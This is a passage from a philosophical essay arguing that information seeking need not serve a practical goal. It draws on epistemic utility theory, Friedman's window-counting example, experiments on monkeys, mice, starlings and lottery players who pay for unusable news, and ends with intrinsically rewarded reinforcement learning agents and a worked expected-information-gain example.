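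Lindley proposed expected information gain as a measure for experiments meant only to increase knowledge. It is the value of information to a forecaster whose only task is to report probabilities and who receives a logarithmic score for them. Frankel and Kamenica point out that the same measure also arises for someone designing a code to make messages as short as possible on average. Both put the same value on any piece of news, so nobody could tell from those values alone whether an agent had the forecaster's seemingly epistemic goal or the code designer's seemingly practical one.

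Recent work in economics leads to a similar conclusion about people who have both kinds of goal. Whitmeyer's *Making Information More Valuable* (2026) compares decision problems using the curve that Ramsey drew, which shows how the expected utility of the best option varies with the agent's credences. Every piece of information is worth at least as much in one problem as in another, from any starting credences, exactly when the first problem's curve minus the second's bends upwards or stays straight. For the poor umbrella, the curve is two straight lines that meet at a credence of 0.8, and evidence that keeps the owner on the same line is worth nothing. The curve for squared error has no straight stretches, so any evidence that may shift the credence is worth something.

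De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, shows that if one agent always values information at least as highly as another, the first agent values it as if they faced the second agent's decision plus a separate one, and received the sum of the two payoffs. For example, an umbrella owner who is also curious about the weather values information as if they faced a second decision, in which they report a credence and are scored on its accuracy.

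### Which of the two is fundamental

These results show that a taste for accuracy can always be represented as an interest in decisions, but they don't show that it is one, because an interest in decisions can equally be represented as a taste for accuracy. When Frankel and Kamenica construct a decision problem to match a given measure of information, the agent chooses which probabilities to report, and the utility of each report is its accuracy score. An opponent of Oddie who uses their theorem to look for the "real" decision behind a forecaster's curiosity may therefore find only the desire to report accurately.

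Levinstein examines what follows if all value is ultimately practical, and says that his results do not refute those who think accuracy is valuable in itself. For simplicity, he also assumes that people place no direct value on their own beliefs. This is a reasonable way to isolate the practical value of a credence, but it excludes the person Oddie had in mind, so the derivation cannot be evidence that no such person exists.

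One argument for the practical view doesn't depend on the mathematics. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that beliefs make sense only through the way they combine with desires to produce action. If so, it would be odd for their value to have nothing to do with action. But even if beliefs in general exist because they guide action, a person may want a particular belief to be accurate for no further reason, just as someone may enjoy food without thinking about nutrition.

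The practical view is less convincing when the decisions have to be invented. Someone curious about whether it rained during the Battle of Hastings can be described as preparing for bets at every possible price, but nobody will offer them those bets. If they know this and still want to find out, their goal is purely epistemic, and the bets are only a way of measuring how much they care about being right.

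The two kinds of motive should sometimes produce different behaviour. Levinstein doubts that any decision he makes will depend on which side of 0.05 or 0.95 his credence in rain falls. Suppose his credence is 0.02, and a report would move it to 0.01 or 0.04. If his doubt is justified, the report has no practical value for him, but it would still improve his expected accuracy as measured by any strictly proper score. A person in his position who paid for the report would seem to be paying for accuracy. Allowing for some unlikely future decision could also explain a payment, but only a very small one.

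The forecaster is therefore a counterexample to step 2 if "choice" means a choice about what to do in the world. Counting the adoption of a credence as a choice would save step 2, but then step 4 would no longer follow, because the forecaster makes that choice only for the sake of accuracy, which is not a practical goal.

### Receiving a score and acting to improve it

The forecaster so far has wanted to be accurate, but a system can also be scored for accuracy without wanting anything or gathering evidence. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the use of these scores both for judging forecasts and for estimating probability distributions from data. In the second use, a statistician might take twenty years of weather records and adjust a model's parameters to minimize its average squared error. The finished model may predict rain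 very well, even though it never chose to consult a barometer or compared the likely results of looking and not looking.

A second program might have the same model and score, plus a list of instruments it could switch on. It calculates the expected squared error after a reading from each instrument, and switches on the one with the largest expected reduction. This program seeks information. It is also goal-directed in the sense defined earlier, because it selects its behaviour for the effect that behaviour tends to have on its score. Oddie's theorem implies that evidence would be expected to improve the accuracy of either program, but the first does nothing to obtain it.

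Levinstein calls gathering evidence, paying for information and conducting experiments "practico-epistemic" activities. The evidence settles what Alice should believe, but investigating is an action, with drawbacks and alternatives like any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* likewise treats norms for beliefs as the field's main subject, and says that the field's arguments also apply to the activities by which people acquire beliefs.

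A source's score can also be very different from the value of consulting it. Levinstein imagines that Alice's friend Bob is always certain of the wrong answer, and that Alice knows it. Bob's credences have the worst possible score. But if he tells Alice he is certain her team lost, she can be certain that it won, so asking him is as good as seeing the result. Someone trying to improve their own accuracy would therefore ask Bob first, even though he would come last in a ranking of forecasters by accuracy.

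Choosing actions to improve a score also creates a problem that doesn't arise when the score is only used to compare credences. Levinstein assumes that a person's credences don't affect the events they concern. *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* presents a dilemma for those who drop such assumptions. If rational belief is a means to accuracy, it may sometimes require credences that are incoherent or that don't follow from the evidence by conditioning. If the usual rules for credences always hold, rationality cannot simply be a matter of aiming at the truth. The difficulty is greater for a forecaster that can act, because it might improve its score by making the weather easier to predict.

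To decide how much to sacrifice for evidence, a forecaster also needs what Pettigrew calls an exchange rate between accuracy and practical utility. If a reduction of 0.1 in squared error is worth 1 unit of practical utility to them, they should give up at most 0.67 units for the umbrella owner's forecast. If the same reduction is worth 1,000 units, they should give up at most about 674. In both cases the goal concerns only the forecaster's own credences, but at the second rate they would sacrifice a thousand times as much of everything else they value to achieve it.

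## A person counting the windows of a skyscraper

Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, imagines wanting to know how many windows the Chrysler Building in Manhattan has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts them, which takes an hour of concentration. During that hour she could learn a great deal else, by watching the street or by thinking through what she already knows, and she has to ignore most of it. Friedman argues that this ordinary piece of research puts the rules of inquiry in conflict with the rules of belief. ("Zetetic" means related to inquiry, and comes from a Greek verb for seeking.)

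She mentions that she might be in the window business. If so, the count serves a practical goal. But someone who was merely curious could spend the same hour counting in the same way.

### Why counting conflicts with learning other things

Friedman discusses two rules that conflict. Her rule for inquirers is that someone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the necessary means to figuring it out. Her rule about knowledge, which hardly any philosopher would deny, is that anyone in a position to come to know something is permitted to come to know it.

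1. To finish the count in time, Friedman must at some point start counting and keep her attention on it. By the rule for inquirers, she ought to do so.
2. If she ought to do something, she may not do anything incompatible with it.
3. Beyond a certain point, learning other things would make her lose count. So she may not learn them.
4. But by the rule about knowledge, she may.

Friedman breaks neither rule by counting, because being allowed to learn something doesn't oblige her to learn it. But the rules give opposite verdicts on the same act. Some philosophers hold a stricter rule, on which people ought to believe whatever their evidence strongly supports. On that rule, Friedman does something wrong whether she counts or not. People run into this conflict constantly because their attention is limited, and they can't count windows while taking in everything else. In another of her examples,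 a diner who should be working out their share of a restaurant bill listens to the next table instead, and learns that someone there had twenty-eight people over for Thanksgiving.

Friedman's preferred solution is to give up the general permission to acquire knowledge, so that coming to know something can be an epistemic mistake. She admits that this means rejecting at least one of two plausible principles, that knowledge is always justified and that forming a justified belief is always permissible. They can't both be true if the diner knows about the Thanksgiving guests but should not have stopped to find out.

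An easier way to resolve the conflict is to treat the rule for inquirers as practical and the rule about knowledge as epistemic. The two rules can then differ without contradicting each other, just as a doctor and an accountant can give different advice about the same holiday.

### Whether reasons to inquire are practical

The easier solution fits the older view of inquiry. In 2003 the philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that people's reasons for doing an experiment depend on their goals, but what they should believe once they have the results depends on the evidence. Someone can check the forecast because they are planning a picnic, but that cannot be why they believe it will be sunny.

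The philosopher David Thorstad defends a similar view of inquiry by agents with limited time and mental capacity, who must neglect some questions to pursue others. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to his work describes two of his arguments. One is that people who criticize an inquiry usually give practical reasons, such as that looking into a conspiracy theory is a waste of time. The other is that nothing about inquiry seems to require epistemic norms to explain it. In *Inquiry and the epistemic*, Thorstad proposes that the traditional rules of belief and the rules of inquiry answer different types of question, which would explain how they can conflict without contradiction. *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* also argues that the norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical.

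Friedman replies that a rule about means and ends can still be epistemic. Many philosophers think people should follow their evidence because doing so is a means to knowing more, but they don't conclude that following it is merely practical. She also finds it arbitrary for a theory of knowledge to cover what people should do with information that happens to reach them but not how they should get the information they need.

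Another argument for epistemic norms of inquiry starts from the way people criticize each other. Suppose someone gets all their nutrition advice from one unreliable website, reads there that coconut oil is good in coffee, and believes it without checking. Their friends will trust them less about nutrition, even if this tip was sound and even if the person has little interest in the subject. People typically respond to a fault in how someone forms beliefs by trusting what that person says less, whereas they usually respond to rudeness or extravagance in other ways.

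One objection is that this argument might also make skipping breakfast an epistemic failing, since hungry people make mistakes. But if a hungry architect asks a colleague to check the calculations, nobody has reason to complain about the missed breakfast, because the failing is careless work, whatever caused it. A more serious limitation is that the reader of the website already has a belief about coconut oil. The example suggests that people should properly investigate the subjects on which they hold opinions, but it gives no reason to think that someone with no opinion about the Chrysler Building ought to count its windows.

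The dispute is partly about the word "practical". A rule can be practical because it tells people what to do, or because it applies only to people who want something. Friedman's rule for inquirers is practical in both ways, but this doesn't mean that the inquirer has a practical goal, since what they want may concern only their own beliefs. Kelly and Thorstad could be right about reasons to inquire even if everyone inquired purely out of curiosity.

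### Believing what one had no wish to know

Kelly's larger aim was to show that epistemic rationality is not a kind of instrumental rationality, the rationality of taking suitable means to one's goals. If it were, evidence would give someone a reason to believe a claim only if believing the truth about it served one of their goals. But people have no wish to know about countless subjects, and they would rather stay ignorant of some, such as the ending of a film they plan to see. Someone who hears the ending from a friend still has an excellent reason to believe it. The diner may not care how the people at the next table spent Thanksgiving, but after hearing that there were twenty-eight guests, they have more reason to believe there were twenty-eight than two.

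An opponent can deny that evidence is enough to create a reason. *Against evidential minimalism* argues that someone can have strong evidence for a claim and fail to believe it without being open to criticism, even when the other minimal conditions for having a reason are met. If ignoring a reason to believe something would open a person to criticism, then this person has no such reason. Someone who thinks epistemic rationality is instrumental could add that the person has no reason because they have no interest in the question.

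This reply is plausible for a diner who forms no belief about the guests, but it doesn't work for one who hears "twenty-eight" and believes "two". Lack of interest may excuse a diner from having a view, but not from having one that the evidence contradicts. So Kelly seems to be right that goals don't affect which answer the evidence supports, even if they help determine which questions a person should take up.

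On Kelly's account, people have a reason to gather evidence only if they have some goal. This agrees with the first step of the argument that information seeking presupposes a practical goal, but it doesn't support the later steps, because the goal could simply be to find out the answer.

### Adding practical and epistemic value

Pettigrew thinks a single rule can replace both of Friedman's. Under this rule, people should inquire when doing so has the highest expected utility, counting both practical benefits and the value they place on accurate credences.

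In Pettigrew's version of the example, Jane is a glazier counting the windows so that she can bid to replace them. She overhears someone say that Madison Avenue runs from north-east to south-west. A few months earlier, she noticed on a map that Park Avenue runs parallel to it, so she could now work out Park Avenue's direction, but only by taking her mind off the windows. Pettigrew compares the two activities using the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea that reasoning, much like observation, rules out possibilities. Jane has counted 2,000 windows and knows there are at most 10,000. She gives each number from 2,001 to 10,000 a credence of 1/8,000, and each of four possible directions for Park Avenue a credence of 1/4. She can then work out how much she can expect each activity to improve her credences, add the practical benefits, and choose the activity with the larger total.

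Now suppose Jane overhears a stranger describing numbness in the face, blurred vision and difficulty walking. She should stop counting and think about what these symptoms mean, even though she still wants to know the number of windows. Pettigrew concludes that Friedman's rule is false. Friedman partly anticipated this, since she says her rule covers only what inquiry requires and that news of an accident at the window factory might override it. Pettigrew's account still has the advantage of explaining how to weigh the count against the emergency.

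It also shows that practical and epistemic reasons for an inquiry can run out at different times. If Jane cares only about her bid, and would submit the same one for any building with more than 3,000 windows, she can stop counting at 3,001, though a curious person would not yet have the answer.

Pettigrew points out that decision theory can assess choices that nobody makes consciously, including those of an animal, a computer or an algorithm. The theory needs only credences and utilities by which to judge the choice. It can therefore show how well a search serves a goal without showing that the searcher has that goal.

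### Trivial truths

For someone who cares about accuracy on every subject equally, counting windows is a poor use of an hour. Suppose there are n possible answers to a question, all equally likely. The expected total of the squared errors of a person's credences in them is

(1 − 1/n)² + (n − 1)(1/n)² = 1 − 1/n

Jane's error is 0.9999 for the 8,000 possible numbers of windows and 0.75 for the four possible directions of Park Avenue. Finding out the answer reduces the error to zero, so finishing the count is worth slightly more than working out the direction of one street. But suppose the rest of the count would take an hour, and Jane could instead use that hour to answer sixty questions like the one about Park Avenue. This would reduce her total error by 45. If every claim counts equally, she should stop counting windows and spend the hour working out whatever is easiest.

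The person counting windows is one form of the problem of trivial truths. Someone who counted the grains of sand on a beach would end up with very accurate credences about how many there are. If all truths are equally worth having, it is hard to explain why physics is a better occupation than counting sand.

Pettigrew answers by giving some claims more weight than others when averaging their errors. He says he might prefer a slight improvement in his credences about the fundamental nature of reality to a large one in his credences about the number of blades of grass on his neighbour's lawn, because the first subject matters more to him. In Jane's case, the count is better than the sixty inferences if she gives each claim about the windows more than about 45 times the weight of each claim about the other subjects.

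The mathematics of accuracy does not determine these weights. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule with any positive weights, so Oddie's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected accuracy holds for the student of sand as well as for the physicist.

One possibility is that the weights come from practical interests, so a question matters to the extent that its answer would improve decisions. This would explain why Jane cares about the windows, but it doesn't fit Pettigrew's own example. The number of blades of grass on a lawn could matter to somebody selling grass seed, while the fundamental nature of reality may affect no decision most people will ever face. If practical interests set the weights, many people who wonder about the universe are wrong to give its fundamental nature more weight than the number of blades of grass.

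A defender of accuracy might instead say that physics has greater scope. A law of nature bears on a huge number of other claims, so learning it improves a person's credences in all of them, whereas the number of grains on a beach has few implications. This difference is real, but it can't fully explain why learning physics is more valuable, because there are also a huge number of truths about sand. A million grains make about 500 billion pairs, and somebody who measured every grain would learn which grain in each pair is larger. The defender could give these truths less weight than the implications of a law of nature, but that lower weight is what scope was supposed to explain.

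The remaining possibility is that the weights come from curiosity. A person gives more weight to some questions simply because they want the answers more. Friedman allows for this when she says that an inquiry may be urgent because someone is deeply curious, for instance about the difference between a domain and a kingdom of life. With weights based on curiosity, the person can still use Pettigrew's method to decide which question to pursue, how much to give up for an answer, and when to turn to something else.

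If curiosity sets the weights, someone who longs to know the number of grains on a beach has as much reason to count them as a physicist has to do physics. Some philosophers hold that wanting something gives a person reason to pursue it only if it is worth wanting, and they could object that the number of grains isn't worth knowing. That objection concerns the goal's value, and it doesn't show that the goal is secretly practical or that the person lacks it. Practical goals can be just as pointless, such as owning the world's largest ball of string.

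So an inquirer needs weights, and practical interests are only one possible source of them. Experiments are needed to find out whether people's curiosity in fact follows what is useful to them.

### What the person counting wants

A glazier and a curious person could value the count equally. Suppose each values a reduction of 1 in squared error on an ordinary question at 1 unit, so the sixty inferences are worth 45 units. The glazier gives the windows no special weight, so knowing the number is worth 1 unit to her in itself, but she expects the finished count to be worth another 50 to her business, for a total of 51. The curious person has no business but gives the windows 51 times the ordinary weight, so the count is also worth 51 units to them. Both should keep counting, because 51 is more than 45, and someone watching could not tell them apart.

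The observer could learn more by changing the circumstances. If another firm wins the contract, the value of the count to the glazier falls from 51 to 1 and she turns to something else, but the curious person keeps counting. The two may also react differently to the answer. A larger building could mean a larger contract for the glazier, while the curious person wants to know the number but doesn't mind whether it is 3,000 or 4,000.

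The curious person is still fully goal-directed. They travel to the building, choose a good place to stand and ignore distractions because these actions tend to produce an answer. They also develop preferences about the world, such as wanting the fog to stay away and the people beside them to stop talking. But these preferences depend entirely on the question. If a passer-by with the architect's plans told them the number, and they believed it, they would stop caring about the fog.

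The curious person's conduct is a counterexample to the fourth step of the argument, which infers a practical goal from the fact that someone gives something up to gather information. The person has a goal, and may plan and work hard to reach it, but the goal is a change in their own beliefs, wanted for its own sake. The new beliefs have to match the facts about the building, but this does not give the person a preference about what those facts are. They also could not get what they want by changing the facts. If they bricked up every window, they would know that the building now had none, but not how many it had when they started.

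When the person can stop counting depends on whether they want an answer or want to be as accurate as possible. If they just want an answer, they can stop once they have counted carefully and are satisfied with the result. Someone who wants to be as accurate as possible has a reason to count again, because they may have missed a row. Pettigrew notes that until a person is certain, there will always be some further evidence that they would expect to improve their credences, though it may be unavailable or not worth the effort or expense of getting. This second person's inquiry ends only when they become certain, run out of ways to check, or find that something else has become more important to them.

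## Monkeys and people who pay for news they cannot use

The glazier stopped counting when another firm won the contract, because the answer no longer had a use. Experimenters can make an answer useless from the start by offering someone early news of an outcome that nobody can change. The recipient has nothing left to choose when the news arrives, so its value under the decision-based definition is zero. If people or animals still give up money, food or effort for it, seeking information does not show that the seeker has a practical use for the answer.

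### Early notice of a drink

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (2009), Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka gave two rhesus macaques a choice between two coloured targets on a screen. A few seconds after choosing, the monkey received either about 1 millilitre of water or 0.04 millilitres. The two amounts were equally likely whichever target the monkey chose. Choosing one colour brought up a symbol that showed which amount was coming, while choosing the other brought up a symbol that did not. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other chose it almost every time.

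The news might have been useful after all, since a monkey that knew a large drink was coming could get its mouth ready and enjoy the water more. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which an informative symbol always appeared 1.5 seconds before the water, so the monkeys had time to prepare no matter which option they chose. The monkeys now chose only whether to learn the size of the drink at once or about two seconds later, and both still preferred to learn at once. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two colours, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one, so they were not just attached to a colour.

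During the first version of the task, the researchers also recorded 47 cells in the midbrain that they took to be dopamine neurons. Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an animal's prospects are better than it expected and fall quiet when they are worse. The recorded cells responded this way both to the size of the drink and to the prospect of information. When only one target was available, an informative target excited them and a random one inhibited them. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information.

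The recordings suggest that the system that teaches monkeys to seek water also teaches them to seek news about it. But the recordings came from only two animals, and the researchers analysed only cells that also responded to water. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka say that their results do not identify the psychological mechanism. The monkeys may have wanted their uncertainty to end, or they may have liked seeing the symbol for a large drink.

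### What people and animals give up

Those monkeys did not have to give up anything for the information. But Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015), in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, found that monkeys reliably gave up water to see advance information.

People will pay money for news they cannot use. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, had 40 people play a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal probability. While waiting for each result, the players chose one of two sets of five cards and watched the cards turn over one at a time. In the informative set, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which players paid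 only if they won. They knew that their choice of cards could not affect the lottery.

Someone who cared only about money would be indifferent between the sets when both were free, and would never pay for the informative one. The players chose it on 44% of all trials. They chose it less often as the price rose, but sometimes bought it even at 5 cents, a quarter of the prize. On average they gave up 2.87% of their available winnings, while someone who always bought the information would have given up 11.25%. The players wanted the information, then, but there were limits to what they would pay for it. In a second experiment with another 40 people, the average sacrifice was 2.75%, and players were slightly keener on the information when the cards turned over faster.

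Bennett and colleagues considered several ordinary explanations. If players had bought the information to learn how the game worked, they should have bought less of it as the session went on, but their choices stayed about the same over seven blocks of trials. Another possibility is that players found the meaningless cards boring. To keep them attentive to both sets, the researchers sometimes showed a white X instead of a card and charged a dollar to anyone who failed to press a key in time. This makes boredom a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

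In a later experiment, reported in Goh, Bennett and colleagues' *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*, participants exerted physical effort to get early news of a lottery they could not influence. In another, reported in *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning*, participants learned the payoffs from experience instead of reading them in the instructions. They chose a worse option more often when it came with immediate news of a delayed outcome.

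The strongest recent evidence from animals comes from mice. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) describes an experiment that Jennifer Bussell and colleagues at Columbia University published in July 2026. Thirsty mice could poke their noses into either of two ports, which were equally likely to give them a sip of water. An odour at one port showed whether water was coming, while the odours at the other did not. The mice chose the informative port 78% of the time. They still preferred it when it dispensed less water than the other port, provided the shortfall was only 4 to 6 microlitres.

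The team also recorded activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region that helps animals make decisions. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, about 20% of the neurons there behaved differently when a mouse expected information. The pattern of neural activity for the value of information was partly distinct from the pattern for the amount of water. This makes it less likely that the mice had mistaken the informative port for one that gave more water, though it doesn't explain why they wanted the information.

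Starlings made the largest sacrifice, in an experiment described in *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025). After each choice, they waited ten seconds before food either came or did not. They preferred an option that gave food 5% of the time to one that gave it 50% of the time when only the 5% option signalled the outcome during the wait. By choosing it, they gave up nine-tenths of the food they could have expected for information they could not use.

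### Choosing which prize to see

People may want early news to learn how much they will receive, or just to look at something pleasant. In one task that separates these motives, a computer draws a prize from each of two lotteries and pays the player the sum. The player can see one of the prizes immediately but cannot influence either.

Suppose the prizes in one lottery have a variance (a measure of spread) of 3,200 and those in the other have a variance of 800, so the total has a variance of 4,000. Seeing the first prize reduces this to 800, while seeing the second reduces it only to 3,200. Players who want to know their total as precisely as possible should therefore look at the more variable lottery, even if its average prize is smaller.

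Of the 257 people who did this task, about half favoured both the more variable lottery and the one with the larger average prize. Another 17% were guided only by the variability, and 18% only by the average. A few showed no consistent preference. In another version, the computer deducted two losses from a starting sum. The 140 people who did this version again tended to look at the more variable lottery, but also at the smaller loss. Their preference for the smaller loss was weaker than the preference for the larger gain, and it was not reliable among those who did the losses first.

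Most people seem to make these choices both to reduce their uncertainty and to see good news, but the balance varies from person to person. In a related task, 90 people could trade prize money for early news, and they were willing to give up a small amount.

### Declining to find out

People also avoid information, sometimes when they could use it. *Physical health mindsets and information avoidance* reports two studies of people's willingness to learn their risk of prediabetes, a condition in which blood sugar is high but not high enough for diabetes. An online calculator could estimate the risk, and somebody at high risk might want to see a doctor or change their diet. The researchers told some participants that a high-risk result would mean further tests. In general, these participants did not avoid the result more often, as they should have if people avoid medical news mainly to escape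 such obligations. This finding is tentative, because about one in six participants failed a question checking that they had understood what they were told.

The studies did not charge people for staying ignorant, so we cannot tell from them how much anyone would give up to avoid the result. But given Good's theorem, even reluctance to see a free risk estimate is hard to explain by its effect on decisions alone. The distress of knowing may be bad in itself, as with Savage's patient who would rather not know whether they are dying.

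### Pleasure and dread

One explanation of the choices in these experiments is that people care about how they feel while waiting as well as about the outcome. They enjoy looking forward to a prize they know is coming, and they may dread a loss they know they cannot avoid.

Whether this makes early news attractive depends on how the feelings change with credence. Let p be a person's credence that they will win, and let s(p) be the pleasure of waiting with that credence. Learning the result at the start of the wait is worth

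p · s(1) + (1 − p) · s(0) − s(p)

If the pleasure is proportional to the credence, the expected value of the news is zero, because on average the disappointment of bad news cancels the delight of good news. If the pleasure grows faster than the credence, so that a certain win is more than twice as enjoyable as an even chance of one, the expected value is positive. This is because the curve of pleasure against credence bends upwards, like the curve in Ramsey's graph of the value of evidence.

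If s(p) = p², for example, the news is worth p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the chance of winning is 50%. A forecaster with credence p expects learning the truth to eliminate the same amount of squared error, p(1 − p). So a person who only wants to enjoy the wait would value the news as much as a forecaster who only wants to be accurate, whatever the chance of winning.

They would disagree if the lottery could bring a loss. If dread grows in the same way, waiting with credence p in a loss is worth −p², and learning the result is worth −p(1 − p). The person who cares about the wait would now give up as much to avoid the news as they gave up before to get it, while the forecaster would value it as before.

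*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* presents a more elaborate model in which the pleasure of anticipation also depends on how much better or worse the news is than expected. The model accounts for how monkeys chose among three targets, which led to informative symbols always, half the time or never. The monkeys preferred the targets that led to informative symbols more often.

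A simpler explanation is conditioning alone, in which an animal comes to like a signal that has often preceded food. Ajuwon and colleagues explain that an animal might learn to like the signal for food but largely ignore the signal for no food. It would then prefer the informative option even if it had no interest in information. To test this, they studied goldfish, which learn by conditioning but are only distantly related to birds and mammals. Eight goldfish each made more than 500 choices between an option that signalled whether food was coming and one that did not. The fish learned what the signals meant but developed no preference for either option.

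So conditioning alone does not seem to be enough, at least in goldfish. But the experiment tested only eight fish, and they waited only five seconds for the outcome. The mice were more likely to choose information when they had longer to wait, so a longer delay might also produce a preference in goldfish.

### Wanting uncertainty to end

Another explanation is that uncertainty is unpleasant in itself, or that ending it is rewarding, whether or not the news is good. Bennett and colleagues represented this with a model that subtracts a penalty for each period of uncertainty. It fitted the choices of 37 of their 40 players better than a model based only on money. They acknowledge that the penalty could be rewritten as a bonus for information without changing any prediction, so choices alone cannot show whether the players disliked uncertainty or enjoyed finding out.

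Varying the chance of winning can help separate this explanation from anticipation. A lottery with a 10% chance of a prize is as uncertain as one with a 90% chance, but the second is much more likely to bring good news. Someone who only wants uncertainty to end should pay the same for early news of either. When Goh and colleagues varied the probabilities this way, the model that best described people's choices included a desire to reduce uncertainty. We still need to combine that desire with other motives to explain why so many people in the two-prize task looked at the larger prize.

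*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* reports a more puzzling result. People paid an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain rewards, and monkeys also paid more for information when the reward was uncertain. But people still paid 0.72 cents for information about rewards that were already certain. A wish to find out what the reward would be therefore cannot explain about two-thirds of what they paid when it was uncertain.

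The predictions of the two explanations, and what the experiments found, can be set side by side:

| Change to the experiment | If people seek pleasant anticipation | If people want uncertainty to end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prospects, same uncertainty | May want the news more | Want it equally | Most people favour seeing the larger prize |
| Losses instead of gains | May avoid the news | Want it equally | People still tend to look at the more variable loss |
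| Nothing left to find out | No reason to pay | No reason to pay | People still pay, but less |

*Three diverse motives for information sharing* used a stock-market game to vary independently whether the news was good, how uncertain the person was, and whether they could use it to change their investments. All three affected whether people chose to inform somebody else. A similar design for information seeking can measure how much of a person's demand for news remains when they cannot use it.

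### A habit with a useful past

People and animals may also have come to prefer information because it is usually useful. A species could acquire this preference through evolution, or an individual could acquire it from experience, as *Metacognition of curiosity* suggests. This explanation is compatible with anticipation and dislike of uncertainty, because it concerns how a person or animal came to want early news, while those concern what they want from it now. For example, evolution might have produced useful investigation by making uncertainty unpleasant.

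The preference that left the starlings with less food in the laboratory could help them find more elsewhere. Ajuwon and colleagues mention a model in which such preferences would maximise the rate at which a foraging animal finds food, provided it could use the news. Suppose a starling could leave as soon as it learned that no food was coming, and immediately try again. It would sit through the ten-second wait only when food was on its way, so it would get one item for every ten seconds of waiting, even if only one attempt in twenty succeeded. With a 50% chance of food and no signals, it would have to sit through every wait and would average one item every twenty seconds. In the experiment the bird could not leave, so choosing the signalled option meant an average of one item for every 200 seconds of waiting.

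Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that seeking information may also help animals learn. Animals learn faster if a signal soon after an action shows whether a reward will follow, because they don't have to wait for the reward itself. In standard models, this kind of learning depended on such signals, but animals had no reason to seek them. An animal that wanted information for its own sake would seek out more of these signals to learn from. The researchers compare this idea to intrinsic rewards for artificial agents.

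In the preprint *Why do we seek information about the future?*, Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026) compared several possible benefits mathematically. They found that the values people and animals place on unusable information are well suited to solving several problems in natural environments, and that combining these values improves performance across different environments. This makes an adaptive origin more plausible, but a preference can be well suited to a problem without having evolved to solve it. Better evidence would come from comparing related species that differ in how useful early news is to them, or from raising animals in surroundings where such news never helps.

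Habit might also explain why people paid when nothing was uncertain. Someone who usually finds informative signals helpful may still favour them in the occasional case where there is nothing to learn. Such a habit need not match the value of information exactly, as long as it works well enough on average.

### Present aims and past benefits

A preference for sweetness helped human ancestors find nourishing food, but someone who chooses a diet drink because it is sweet is not trying to get calories. Similarly, early news may appeal to starlings because it helped their ancestors find food. That benefit explains why a starling has the preference, but the bird need not be trying to find food when it seeks early news.

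This matters for the third and fourth steps of the argument. The third moves from sacrificing something for information to behaviour that looks like preparation for a choice, and the fourth moves from that behaviour to a practical goal. A defender of the argument can still say that the starling behaves as if it could leave when the news is bad. Its preference would be useful if it could leave, but in the experiment it cannot. Inferring a present practical aim from its behaviour would confuse the bird's aims with the effects that shaped them.

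A habit that a person adopts deliberately can have a practical goal even when one instance of it doesn't serve that goal. Somebody may open every letter immediately because some letters contain bills, even though others are advertisements. But a person with such a policy should be willing to make an exception when they know that a letter is useless and opening it costs money. In the first experiment by Bennett and colleagues, the informative cards cost money on 84 trials, so each player had 84 chances to make that exception. Players still bought the useless news on some of those trials.

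An opponent might object that researchers call information useless too quickly. *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking*, which studied people early in the COVID-19 pandemic, concludes that they generally pursue useful information, even where earlier work had attributed their interest to curiosity alone. The objection is fair for answers to general questions, since an outsider cannot easily know how somebody might later use them. Early news could even help a lottery player who uses the wait to plan how to spend the prize. But there is little to plan for a 20-cent prize that will arrive within seconds, or for a sip of water that a monkey will get anyway.

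A more cautious version of the argument might survive, namely that nobody seeks information about a subject unless they have some practical interest in how it turns out. In the experiments with monkeys, mice, starlings and lottery players, the news was about something the seekers wanted, such as water, food or money, so they had practical goals even though the news could not help them achieve those goals. The cautious version is still much weaker than step 2, because an interest in the outcome is not the same as a decision that the information could improve. It also conflicts with other evidence, since *The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* cites research in which people and animals wanted unusable information about neutral events as well as pleasant and unpleasant ones.

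## Artificial agents rewarded only for learning

The monkeys and lottery players who gave something up for useless news still wanted the water or money the news was about. An artificial agent can provide a cleaner test, because its designers choose its goal. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward, which usually measures success at a task such as winning a game. An intrinsic reward instead measures learning or surprise itself, whether or not this helps with any outside task. An agent that receives only intrinsic rewards has no outside task that information could help with. If it still plans and makes sacrifices to gather information, that behaviour can't be evidence of a practical goal.

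### How much an experiment teaches

One natural basis for such a reward is expected information gain, the average amount by which an observation shifts credences over hypotheses. To calculate it, an agent needs a measure of its uncertainty. If its credences in the hypotheses are p₁, p₂ and so on, its uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is 1 bit for two equally likely theories and 0 for an agent that is certain which theory is true. The expected information gain of an observation is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it:

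EIG = H(before) − Σₑ P(e) · H(after e)

Suppose an agent considers two theories equally likely, and an experiment has a positive result with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Either result leaves the agent with a credence of 0.9 in one theory and 0.1 in the other, reducing its uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits. The experiment's expected information gain is therefore about 0.53 bits. A fair coin toss is just as hard to predict, but it provides no information about the theories because it leaves both credences at 0.5.

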